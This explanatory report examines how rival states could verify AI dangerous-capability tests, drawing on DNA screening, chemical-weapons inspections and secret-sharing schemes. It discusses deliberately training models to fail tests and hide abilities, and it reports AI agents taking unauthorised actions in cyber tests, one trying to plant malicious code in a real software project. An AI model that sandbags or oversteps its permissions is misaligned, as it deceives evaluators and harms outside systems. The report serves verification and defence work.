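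After screening, the database can give the manufacturer a signed, dated statement of how many fragments it compared with which version of the list. This helps the manufacturer show that it followed the rules. The statement is very similar to an attested AI test because it identifies the specification without showing that it is adequate, so it would be true even if that version of the list omitted a hazard.

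### Finding errors without reading the list

False alarms are the easier errors to find, because a customer with a harmless order will complain. Baum and colleagues screened more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. The system would have denied 0.272% of them. The researchers investigated the matches and counted 30 false alarms, about one in 5,000 orders or one in 14 denials. All 30 came from strains or mutants that were missing from GenBank, the public sequence database, and belonged to viruses related to controlled ones.

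The 2024 version had reported no false alarms, on the grounds that every denied gene was closely related to a listed hazard. Whether such a denial is an error depends on what the list is supposed to cover, which the cryptography does not determine.

When an order matches a public hazard, the system shows which one, so the customer can dispute the match. For a secret hazard, the system would have to withhold that information. The customer would then be like a state that must halt training because of a test question it is not allowed to see.

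Misses are harder to find because nobody complains when a hazard passes screening. DNA manufacturers prepared three sets of test sequences for SecureDNA, including one with sequences from every species on the American, European and Australia Group control lists. (The Australia Group is a group of states that coordinate export controls.) The 2026 paper reports no misses among the controlled sequences it evaluated. A result like this puts a limit on the error rate for the kinds of hazards tested, but not for hazards that the test designers did not know or think of.

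SecureDNA's designers also tested their predictions on a harmless virus that infects bacteria. A red team, playing the attacker, submitted thousands of altered sequences, and the designers measured how well the altered viruses worked. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with a list, because they determined by experiment which versions counted as hazards. But the harmless virus is still a proxy, so the designers have to assume that dangerous viruses behave similarly.

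The industry has used test sequences for years. Diggans and Leproust (2019) explain in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA manufacturers, gives prospective members a set to run through their own screening systems. Each company keeps its system's details private. Diggans and Leproust found it hard to say when such a system is good enough, partly because official US guidance set no required rates for misses or false alarms.

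### Faithful screening with an incomplete list

In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers showed how much a screening tool can miss even when it works as intended. AI programs can now propose versions of a protein that have a different sequence but may keep its function. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the software that DNA manufacturers use would recognise such versions of known hazardous proteins. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the researchers generated more than 75,000 variants, and the tools did not catch them consistently.

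The makers of the tools then updated them. According to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, the updated tools flagged 97% of the redesigned sequences. A follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, describes a harder test of four updated tools. Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after another upgrade.

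Attestations of these screening runs would have correctly shown whether an old or new version was used, but only the outside challenge showed that the old versions missed hazards they were supposed to catch.

The study has its own validity problem. The team worked entirely on computers and did not make the proteins, so some of the sequences the tools missed may have been harmless. The 97% therefore measures how well the tools recognise variants that a program predicts to be dangerous. Making the proteins would show more reliably which variants are dangerous, but the researchers would have to produce hazardous material.

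Updates also cover only hazards that somebody already recognises. According to a comment on the study collected by the Science Media Centre, companies screen for known proteins of concern, and predicting new ones remains a significant challenge. SecureDNA's designers expect protein design to gradually undermine their own system. Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond sequence similarity*, want screening to move towards judging a sequence by what it does. People from SecureDNA, Microsoft and the US government's centre for AI standards co-wrote the paper, so the makers of these tools seem to agree that a list will not be enough.

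### Tiered access to the study's data

Other researchers can't check a study like this without its data and code, which could also help someone evade screening. The team and the journal *Science* agreed to publish the paper and store the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

Microsoft says the material is divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive data and the most sensitive software. A researcher who wants access tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that restricts how they use the material and whom they may show it to. They receive only the tier they need. The arrangement also provides for declassifying material that is no longer dangerous, and for a successor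 if IBBIS cannot continue.

This is better than asking readers to trust the authors, because a sceptical expert has a way to repeat the analysis. It works less well for readers who distrust the custodian. Tessa Alexanian, the study's second author, works at IBBIS. This matters little when both parties want better screening, but a rival state would object to a custodian that had helped write the test. The committee would also face an awkward choice if the rival's weapons scientists applied, since they may be best able to find a flaw in the test but would also have the most use for the material.

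### Instruments that report only listed chemicals

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to chemical plants to check that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The plants' owners worry that a full chemical analysis might reveal commercial secrets about what they make and how.

The inspectors' main instrument separates a sample into its components, breaks up their molecules and records the pattern of fragments. Software then compares each pattern with a library of known ones. In restricted mode, the software reports only matches with an agreed library of chemicals relevant to the Convention and hides the rest of the reading. An attribute test on a warhead has a similar purpose, but the technical problem is easier here because inspectors can first run a harmless mixture of known chemicals to check that the instrument detects them.

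The restriction creates the same weakness as an incomplete hazard list. If the library lacks a dangerous chemical, the instrument can measure it accurately and still report nothing. Official lists can lag behind real threats by years. The nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 belonged to a group that the Convention's schedules did not cover until June 2020.

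The agent was illegal despite the delay, because the Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not the schedules list it. Chemists could also still identify it, because the laboratories that analysed the Salisbury samples for the OPCW could examine the full reading. A restricted reading is a reasonable way to protect a factory's secrets in a routine inspection, but investigators need an open analysis when they don't know what to expect.

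### Prepared samples and second laboratories

When samples leave the site, the Convention's Verification Annex requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse them. The laboratories belong to different countries, and each has its own staff and procedures. The inspected state may keep part of each sample so it can run its own analysis if it disputes the result.

A laboratory earns its designation through proficiency tests, which the OPCW organises twice a year. One laboratory prepares samples that may contain relevant chemicals, along with other chemicals meant to make the relevant ones harder to find. The participants don't know what is in the samples and have 15 days to report. They must support each identification with data, normally from at least two techniques, and they fail the test if they report a relevant chemical that isn't there. To stay designated, a laboratory needs top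 marks in at least two of its last three tests and no worse than a slightly lower mark in the other.

The organisers know the right answers, so they can judge a laboratory without supervising everything it does. Suppose each test contains six chemicals and a mediocre laboratory has an 80% chance of identifying each one. It would identify all six with probability $0.8^6\approx0.26$, and would do so in three consecutive tests less than 2% of the time. A laboratory with a 99% chance of identifying each chemical would get a perfect record over three tests only about 83% of the time, which is a good reason to tolerate one lower mark. The laboratories also need outside accreditation of their quality systems, so their procedures get some outside review.

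Passing the tests is good evidence that a laboratory can identify chemicals and mixtures like those tested, but weaker evidence that it can identify an unfamiliar agent in a badly degraded sample.

Control samples can also accompany the real ones to check that a laboratory is working properly. One such control caused a dispute after the Salisbury poisoning. In April 2018, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW's director-general replied that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample prepared by the OPCW and had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. A blind control is useful because the laboratory cannot recognise it, but this also means that anyone who sees only the laboratory's report can mistake it for evidence. Two rival states should therefore commit to the contents of each control beforehand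 in a sealed record, which they can open to settle such a dispute.

### What AI examiners could borrow

Prepared samples may be the most useful of these methods for AI tests. An organiser could teach some harmless models an invented subject, such as the chemistry of a fictional planet, and train them to hide what they know. The examiners would receive these models mixed with others that had never learned the subject. If they had to pick the five trained models out of ten, they would have a 1 in 252 chance of guessing correctly. The test would measure whether the examiners can draw out a hidden ability, which they would also need to do when testing real models for biological risk. It would not show that the examiners' tasks represent the danger, and a planted ability may be easier to find than one a state has worked hard to conceal.

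AI examiners can use duplicate analysis, but they should read the results differently. Two competent laboratories should find the same chemical, so a disagreement suggests that one made a mistake, but two teams of AI examiners may get different scores because one elicited more from the model. If the higher score is free of cheating and scoring errors, it is the better evidence of what the model can do. Agreement on a low score is reassuring only if the teams worked independently, because a second team with the same inadequate harness adds almost no evidence.

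Tiered access would also be fairly easy to adapt to AI evaluations. Many people could read the definitions and a few harmless sample tasks, fewer could read the full tasks, and a handful could see the results of the most dangerous ones. The states would have to choose the reviewers jointly. Each state would need at least one expert in the highest tier to be confident that the other had not biased the test.

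SecureDNA's method of curating its list is harder to copy in AI tests. Its staff can add rough entries for a new hazard immediately and refine them later, because each entry works independently. The tasks in an AI test usually contribute to a single score, so adding tasks would reopen the negotiation over the threshold, just as correcting them would. States could avoid some of this by agreeing that success on any one of certain tasks is enough to trigger a halt in training, but then a single faulty task could cause one.

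Matching depends most on having something definite to find. A DNA fragment either equals an entry on the list or does not, and a chemical has a pattern that any good laboratory can reproduce. Both systems can therefore hide almost everything else and still give a meaningful answer. Examiners can't look up a capability in a model's weights, because it has no such signature there. They have to infer it from what the model does, and they need the full answers to interpret a low score. A restricted reading would hide those answers.

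Chemical inspectors can also identify a substance that isn't on their list and measure how toxic it is before anyone amends the schedules. Two states could likewise write a treaty that bans "serious help with a weapon" whether or not a task on their list detects it, but they would have no separate measurement to settle whether an unlisted ability qualifies.

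## What governments propose and share about dangerous-capability tests

States have no treaty on dangerous AI capabilities like the one chemical weapons inspectors work under, which almost every state has joined. Researchers have drafted proposals for an AI treaty, and friendly governments have begun to share some of their tests. The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks but have settled very little.

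### Evaluating a rival's model

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement, assuming that a well-resourced state would try to cheat. They regard evaluations as a more direct measure of AI progress than training computation. For an evaluation to work between rivals, the examiners must have the right model, both sides' secrets must stay safe, and the test must measure what it is supposed to.

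An enclave can hash the model during the test and again when the state uses it, to confirm that it is the right one. The rival could also rerun part of the training and check that it produces the same weights. Scher and Thiergart thought this was mostly solved in principle and one to four years from practical use, but they doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a state.

Developers often change a model between an outside test and its release, so the hashes will differ even if nobody has cheated. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-proof record of every change, which could show that the released model is the tested one with only a few modifications. The treaty would still need a rule for which modifications are too small to require a new test.

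Some of their alternatives need much less technology. Inspectors could watch the tests, or the rival could repeat part of an evaluation the other state reported. Suppose a state changes five answers out of 100 to lower its score from 42 to 37, below a trigger at 40. If the rival repeats 20 questions chosen at random, it has a 68% chance of including at least one of the five, and if it repeats 45, the chance is 95%. Repeating questions works as a check only if unaltered ones get the same answers again, which did not happen in the Attestable Audits experiment.

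A state may have a better model than the one it submits for testing. Testing the submitted model can't rule this out, but intelligence agencies could help. Scher and Thiergart note that powerful AI would bring large economic and military benefits, so a state would probably use it, and outsiders might notice. If a country's companies were automating work that its declared model could not do, its rival would have good reason to suspect a second model. But AI research and cyber operations, two of the most important uses, would be hard to observe.

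Scher and Thiergart are least confident about the last condition. They describe making evaluations secure as a set of mostly narrow technical problems, but making them effective as "a complex and long-term scientific endeavor" that may not succeed even after engineers have solved the security problems. They think it may be impossible to prove that testers have adequately elicited the capabilities of a sufficiently advanced system.

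Events since 2024 fit this judgement fairly well. The 2026 double-blind pilot protected a real model and real test questions in the same enclave, whereas METR declined to endorse any of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The conditions can also conflict, because thorough elicitation needs more access to the model than an enclave easily allows. Scher and Thiergart propose inspectors in a data centre that both sides trust, or possibly an "evaluations bot", a jointly built AI system to experiment on the weights in place of foreign examiners. The bot would solve the access problem, but both states would need evidence that it was good at eliciting capabilities and favoured neither side. The states could test it on prepared models with hidden abilities, as the OPCW tests laboratories on prepared samples.

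### Checking everything outside the test

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger scheme that includes the evaluation. The inspected state declares how it uses its AI chips, and the other state must verify four things. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the treaty on weapons help.

| What the other state must verify | How a state could cheat otherwise |
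|---|---|
| Declared models and their outputs came about as claimed | Submit a weaker model under false pretences |
| Evaluation results are correct | Report a false score |
| Known data centres have no unexplained computing | Train a second model beside the declared one |
| Nobody has hidden data centres or large collections of chips | Train a second model somewhere else |

An attested evaluation deals mainly with the second row. The other three rows concern whether the state has a stronger model than the one it submitted.

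Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of checking, which they call layers:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network connections between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They want each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that the agreement survives if one layer fails. They expect that a determined state could currently get around the three technical layers. The three layers that rely on people need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a state that chooses loyal staff and watches them closely.

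A whistleblower could still supply evidence that an enclave cannot. The engineers would know, for example, if they had trained the model to fail the agreed tasks. An interviewer could also ask whether the team had seen better results from the same model with different tools.

The scheme covers the use of thousands of chips over several months, which is enough to oversee frontier training without intruding on small projects. This leaves a gap for the weapons treaty, because a state might need far fewer chips to fine-tune an audited model for weapons work, and the scheme might not detect it.

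Baker and colleagues mention a rule, very similar to the one in the hypothetical treaty, that requires new models to take specific tests of how much they widen access to weapons of mass destruction. They explain how to verify the result but not how to choose the test. They write that even a robustly verified score below an agreed threshold needs a separate analysis to determine whether the rule addresses the concern behind it. Neither they nor Scher and Thiergart treat running a test faithfully as a substitute for choosing a valid one.

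### A limit on computation instead

Governments could avoid arguments about a test by limiting something easier to count, such as the arithmetic operations used in training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China do this. The coalition would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs about $10^{15}$ useful operations per second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach $10^{24}$ operations.

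This approach lets two rivals print the number $10^{24}$ in a public treaty without revealing anything dangerous, and neither has to hide tasks from the other. They could still disagree about where to set the limit, but both would understand what it meant. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, would govern the agreement.

The amount of computation is only a proxy for danger, much as the number of missiles was a proxy for the number of warheads. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they choose a low limit. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the computation the agreement would allow. Better algorithms would let later models do more within the limit. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds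 every year, a legal training run could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. The proposal therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, though such research is much harder to define and monitor than the amount of computation.

A limit on training computation would stop many harmless models and could miss a dangerous one that needed little computation to train. A capability test could in principle tell harmless models from dangerous ones, but its result depends on how well the testers draw out what a model can do. States that could not agree on a test might still agree on a limit. A limit would be less useful once a dangerous model existed, because running a finished model takes far less computation than training it.

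### What friendly institutes might share

Governments that already trust each other have an easier task than rivals do, but even they have reasons to withhold details of dangerous-capability tests. Several countries founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. Participants at its first meeting agreed to share research, domestic evaluation results, ways of interpreting tests, and software, but only "as appropriate". In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) tries to work out what would be appropriate for the British and American institutes to share, since they have the closest relations with leading AI companies.

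For information that would be useful to share, she asks whether it might contain a company's secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it by default. If either is clearly yes, they should keep it from the network, though they might share it with a particular ally. They should decide the remaining cases individually. The parts of a treaty test fall into her categories as follows.

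| Part of the test | Thurnherr's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Standards for which models to test and how | Share by default |
| Software for running tests | Share by default |
| Detailed methods, including tasks and elicitation | Decide case by case |
| Results, once the model is public | Decide case by case |
| Results before release | Withhold from the network |
| Access to the model before release | Withhold from the network |

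Detailed methods fall in the middle because they could help more institutes run competent evaluations, but could also help malicious actors draw out dangerous capabilities and competitors build better models. Results can be sensitive too, because they may point a competitor towards research it had not thought promising.

The treaty depends most on the lower rows of the table. Two states could exchange standards and software without learning whether either had a dangerous model. To apply a trigger before a model enters use, they would have to share at least a test outcome that Thurnherr would withhold even from a network of mostly friendly countries. Each rival would have only one recipient to worry about, but that recipient would be the competitor it fears most.

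She also thinks setting risk thresholds may be a political decision for each jurisdiction, while estimates of the likelihood of a harmful event can rest on shared evidence. This division would not work for a treaty with a common trigger. But it suggests that, in negotiations, experts should compare their evidence about what models can do before governments argue about how much risk to accept.

Sharing everything might not produce the best tests anyway. Thurnherr warns of a research monoculture, in which institutes that avoid duplicating each other's work all depend on the same methods. Two states might therefore do better to share one test and let each run a second of its own.

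Her categories are broad, and she rates the risks and benefits by judgement instead of measuring them. She recommends dividing the categories further. An institute might decide, for instance, that it can safely share a method for finding faults in scoring programs but not one for eliciting help with a pathogen.

### Access between partners

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has had some of the best access of any government body. Marta Granados Hernández writes in a commentary for the think tank CEPA that it was the only non-American organisation allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos when Anthropic decided that the model was too dangerous to release. The institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. But it cannot impose decisions on companies or governments, and its access depends largely on their cooperation.

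In September 2026, that cooperation failed for at least one model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The report cited people familiar with the matter, who said the decision had caused concern in the British government. A government spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

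Neither side gave a public reason. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during cyber tests, 17 of which involved the previous model, Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled some safeguards, and it found no real-world harm. Anthropic admitted failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour, and paused some outside cyber evaluations. This episode may have influenced Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1, but no public evidence shows that it did. Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations. That explains little, because it had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and the institute had still tested it.

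When a company and a friendly government miss a test, a later one can partly make up for it. Under a treaty, a state could refuse every test it expected to fail. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can presume a state has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate with verification, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, a state would be better off refusing a test than failing it.

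The unauthorised actions show why the rule might need an exception. If a test had let agents attack outside systems, a state could reasonably want to delay the next test until the examiners had fixed their safeguards. It could also invent such a concern to gain time. The treaty could allow a short delay for safety reasons but forbid the state to train or use the model in the meantime, so that the state would not benefit from delaying.

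### The same tests in China and the West

Chinese and Western researchers already use some of the same tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Lab, assesses 18 models for seven kinds of risk, including biological and chemical misuse. Eight of the models were Chinese, nine American and one French. The researchers ran some of their evaluations with Inspect, open-source software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Inspect suits tasks where a model has to use tools over many steps.

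They also used tests written in the United States. To measure general ability, they gave the models questions from AIME and USACO, which are mathematics and computing competitions for school students. Nobody had to negotiate over these questions because they were public and harmless. Each side can run them on the other's public models and compare results.

Shanghai AI Lab also divides its findings into zones that resemble a treaty trigger. Models in the green zone need only routine monitoring, while those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled use. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk is under control. None of the 18 models crossed a red line. In biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and they thought stronger claims would require more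 detailed study of how an attacker might use a model. Anthropic expressed similar uncertainty when it treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached its CB-1 threshold.

Negotiators could start from these similarities, but the same test can still produce different results. The Shanghai researchers ran some models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. The table gives the models' scores on AIME and on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants.

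| Model | AIME, thinking | AIME, no thinking | GAIA, thinking | GAIA, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 56.4% |
| Qwen-3-32b | 76.7% | 33.3% | 26.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-3-8b | 56.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 12.7% |

If the trigger were a score of 50% on AIME, all three models would exceed it with thinking on and none would with it off. On GAIA, the larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba did better with thinking off, so the states could not simply require thinking mode for every test. They would have to try several settings and decide whether the highest score counts.

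The researchers tested the proprietary American models without access to the weights, so they could not remove the safety training. They also had no access to American companies' unreleased models. A treaty test would require access to both the weights and the unreleased models.

Public questions are also easy to prepare for, but keeping questions secret would remove the openness that made agreement easy. The two countries therefore share specifications for harmless public tasks, but each keeps its most sensitive tests to itself. CEPA reports that since June 2026 the United States has had a classified process for benchmarking models, which a Chinese laboratory could hardly copy or inspect.

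### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and China held their first official AI dialogue of 2026 in September, as part of trade talks. China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the governments agreed to keep exchanging views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

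ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one to "AI". This difference is harmless in an exchange of views, but a trigger would need much closer agreement on words, since "Super Intelligence" could mean either every AI model or only systems far more capable than people.

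Neither quoted announcement mentions tests, nor does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the United States expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Bessent thus put testing on the agenda publicly, but he described an exchange of methods and did not propose a joint test or any duty to act on a result.

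Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that Trump said both men favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a journalist asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology, which makes an early treaty with a binding trigger unlikely.

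The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says that officials were still settling the topics and participants and were preparing through the trade mechanism. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the first round. Trade officials can arrange an exchange of testing standards, but experts on weapons and AI would have to judge whether a test measures serious help with a weapon, and their governments may not want them to meet.

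The two sides could still usefully exchange best practices without revealing secrets. Under Thurnherr's scheme, they could discuss standards, software and the definition of an incident at little risk. They could also compare how they decide that a model's capabilities have been adequately elicited, which would reveal disagreements before either side had a particular model to defend.

The incident channel might be useful sooner. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA that he could imagine governments sharing warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. The recipient would want evidence that the warning was genuine, and an attestation of the test behind it could provide some.

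## A worked procedure for two rival states

Suppose states A and B agree in principle to test whether their models can give serious help with a weapon. Each will submit its models if the other does, but neither will show the other its weights or its most sensitive test tasks. Most of the steps they need exist somewhere, but no two rival states are known to have combined them.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
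| 1. Agree on an unclassified definition and on the rules | Used for a commercial safety benchmark |
| 2. Have each state write its own test | Constructed for this example |
| 3. Commit to both tests, then to the models | Proposed for AI benchmarks |
| 4. Split the keys to the tests | Used in DNA screening; constructed for this example in AI testing |
| 5. Check the sealed tests | Random opening proposed for AI benchmarks; the rest adapted from other fields |
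| 6. Run both tests on both states' models | Used in the double-blind pilots, with one model and one test at a time |
| 7. Combine the results | Constructed for this example |
| 8. Settle disputes, revise the tests and retire old tasks | Proposed for AI benchmarks and AI agreements |

The states could first rehearse all eight steps on a harmless subject. Rivals have jointly tried out a measurement method before. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests. The two countries were still competing to build nuclear weapons at the time.

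### The definition and the rules

The states first agree on a definition of serious help that both can publish. For example, they could agree that a model gives serious help if people with basic training who use it complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks at least twice as often as people who have only the internet. This definition reveals nothing about either state's weapons. A trial of this kind could also settle a dispute about a model, even if it is too slow to repeat every time. The definition should list the abilities that count, such as planning and troubleshooting, and set the number of tasks each test must devote to each one. Thurnherr would let AI safety institutes share such standards by default, and AILuminate's working groups agreed on its hazard categories while its prompts were kept secret.

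The states also need rules for running the tests. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose an exam for language models that works like the international school olympiads, with public rules and sealed problems. Their sample rules limit input and output length, time per problem and the number of tool calls. They expect to prevent many disputes by also specifying how often to repeat a run after a technical fault and how to handle random variation, for instance by averaging a fixed number of runs.

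Cruz and Aji would keep even the types of problem secret, so that developers have to prepare broadly. The two states cannot do this, because they must agree which abilities a test should cover before either can object that it omits an important one. But once they publish the list of abilities, each state knows which subjects to train its model to do badly in.

### Writing the tests and committing to them

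Each state writes a test of 200 tasks. Using a single author would be simpler, but that author would have its own interests. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, warn that companies that write hidden tests may have business ties to the developers they evaluate, and that their experts' preferences will favour models trained on the same companies' data. Under the treaty, this bias would hurt the author's side because a high score can halt training, so an author would be tempted to choose tasks unfamiliar to its own state's models. Having two authors gives some protection because their temptations are opposite.

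The order of events matters:

1. Each state commits to its tasks, with a separate hash for each task.
2. Each state commits to the models it will submit.
3. Only then does anybody open or run a task.

This order keeps A from training its model to fail B's tasks and keeps B from rewriting its tasks once it knows how A's model performs. Cruz and Aji likewise freeze the models before revealing any problems and publish a hash of the encrypted problems so outsiders can check that nobody changed them.

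A can still prepare its model for A's own test, because the people who wrote it know the tasks. Cruz and Aji would bar test authors from entering models, just as the school olympiads bar people who contribute problems from training students. A state could promise the same, but its rival could check the promise only through whistleblowers, interviews or spies. B should therefore assume that A's model may score low on A's test however capable it is.

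### Splitting the keys

Each state encrypts its test and gives the other the encrypted copy. Splitting the key into shares (threshold secret sharing), as SecureDNA does, can prevent B from reading A's test early and A from withdrawing it when a bad result seems likely.

Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three shares should recover it. The owner picks a random slope, here 3, and calculates points on the line

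$$f(x)=7+3x,$$

keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The shares are $f(1)=10$, $f(2)=2$ and $f(3)=5$. Two shares determine the line, and the line gives the key at $x=0$. Someone who has only $f(1)=10$ learns nothing, because every possible key from 0 to 10 fits some slope. Real keys are far too large to guess.

A and B could each hold two of the five shares of each test's key, and a neutral custodian could hold the fifth. SecureDNA's system requires only three shares, but this one should require four, so that neither state can open a test without the other. The test could still be opened if one share were lost. But either state could block a test by withholding both its shares. The treaty should treat this like any other refusal to be tested and presume a violation.

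Anyone who collects four shares can reconstruct the key, so only the enclave should combine them. Each holder checks the enclave's attestation, then sends its share encrypted so that only that enclave can read it. Splitting the key protects the deposited copy, but A's authors still know what they wrote.

### Reading everything

Before A accepts that B's test can halt A's training, it will want to know whether the test is fair. B will want to know whether A's test would catch anything. A panel of cleared experts from both states could read both tests in full. The panel can find missing subjects by comparing each test with the definition. It can also find ambiguous questions and wrong answers, though it will overlook some. Three experts reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI still found about 80 faulty ones later.

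The drawback is that A's experts would go home knowing what B's weapons scientists consider important. Scher and colleagues describe confidentiality duties for inspection staff, backed by criminal penalties, but a state is unlikely to prosecute its own expert for reporting to it. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for a different kind of inspection, that inspectors live on site and have limited contact with their home country. Isolation only delays a leak, but a delay may be enough for tasks that the states will soon retire.

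An AI reviewer would be easier than a human auditor to keep from leaking the tasks because, as Baker and colleagues point out, its memory can be wiped. It could read every task inside the enclave and report only how many look faulty. The approach is promising because an AI-assisted review flagged many errors in FrontierMath that human vetting had missed. The states would first have to test the reviewer on tasks with planted errors and make sure that neither state had trained it to overlook a particular kind of error.

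*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to check answers without revealing them. Each expert writes questions with short answers and hashes the answers. An auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who hash their own answers. The auditor then drops every question for which the hashes don't match. A and B could use this to confirm an answer key without telling each other any of the answers.

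The method has serious weaknesses when rivals use it. It reveals the questions and works only for short, exact answers. B's experts could also answer wrongly on purpose to remove tasks that B's models would solve. And a state could find an answer by hashing every likely candidate. To slow this down, Bricman suggests a hash that takes one processor core about a minute to compute. But if the answer is one of a million chemical names, 1,000 cores could still try them all in under 17 hours.

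### Opening a random sample

If the states will not let a panel read every task, they can open a sample. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes how an auditor could do this when the owner of the tasks might cheat. The owner commits to each task separately, the auditor picks some at random, and the owner opens only those. For the treaty, each state could commit to a random number, and the sum of the two would determine the sample, so neither state could control which tasks were opened.

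Suppose 20 of B's 200 tasks are defective and A opens 30. The chance of finding at least one defective task is

$$1-\binom{180}{30}\Big/\binom{200}{30}\approx0.97.$$

Rajore and colleagues use a simpler formula that treats each draw as independent, which gives $1-0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. The chance of drawing at least one defective task falls quickly as defects become rarer, to about 56% with five defective tasks and about 28% with two.

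The states should agree beforehand on how many defects they will tolerate in a sample of 30 problems. One defect cannot be enough to reject a test, because honest authors make mistakes too. Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of the original FrontierMath problems, and a sample of 30 from a test with that many defects would almost certainly contain several.

The 30 opened tasks are used up, because A now knows them and could train its next model to fail them. That leaves 170. A sample also cannot reveal that the test leaves out an important ability, since every opened task may still be sound. The quotas in the definition help a little. If B had to write 40 troubleshooting tasks and none of the 30 opened tasks is about troubleshooting, A has good reason to complain. But the quotas don't help if the definition itself overlooks an ability, because the sample will still match the definition.

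Rajore and colleagues also warn that a dishonest owner could show the auditor a good test and then run a poor one. They solve this by making the owner commit to the test only once. During the evaluation, the enclave receives the same commitment and checks that the tasks it runs match it.

### Testing the test with reference models

The states can also check a sealed test without reading its tasks, by running it on reference models whose capabilities they already agree on. The OPCW does something similar when it tests laboratories by sending them prepared samples. If the sealed test flags every dangerous reference model and clears every harmless one, it seems to work, whatever its tasks are.

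This takes more models than one might expect. A test with sensitivity $s$ flags all of $n$ dangerous models with probability $s^n$. The lowest sensitivity that is still plausible at 95% confidence is therefore

$$s=0.05^{1/n}.$$

Ten correct detections out of ten support a sensitivity of only about 74%. If the test misses one of the ten, the figure drops to about 61%. To support 90%, the test has to flag 29 out of 29. These figures assume that the tested models resemble a random sample of the models the treaty will have to deal with. Twenty-nine fine-tuned versions of the same model would be much weaker evidence, because a test that catches one would probably catch them all.

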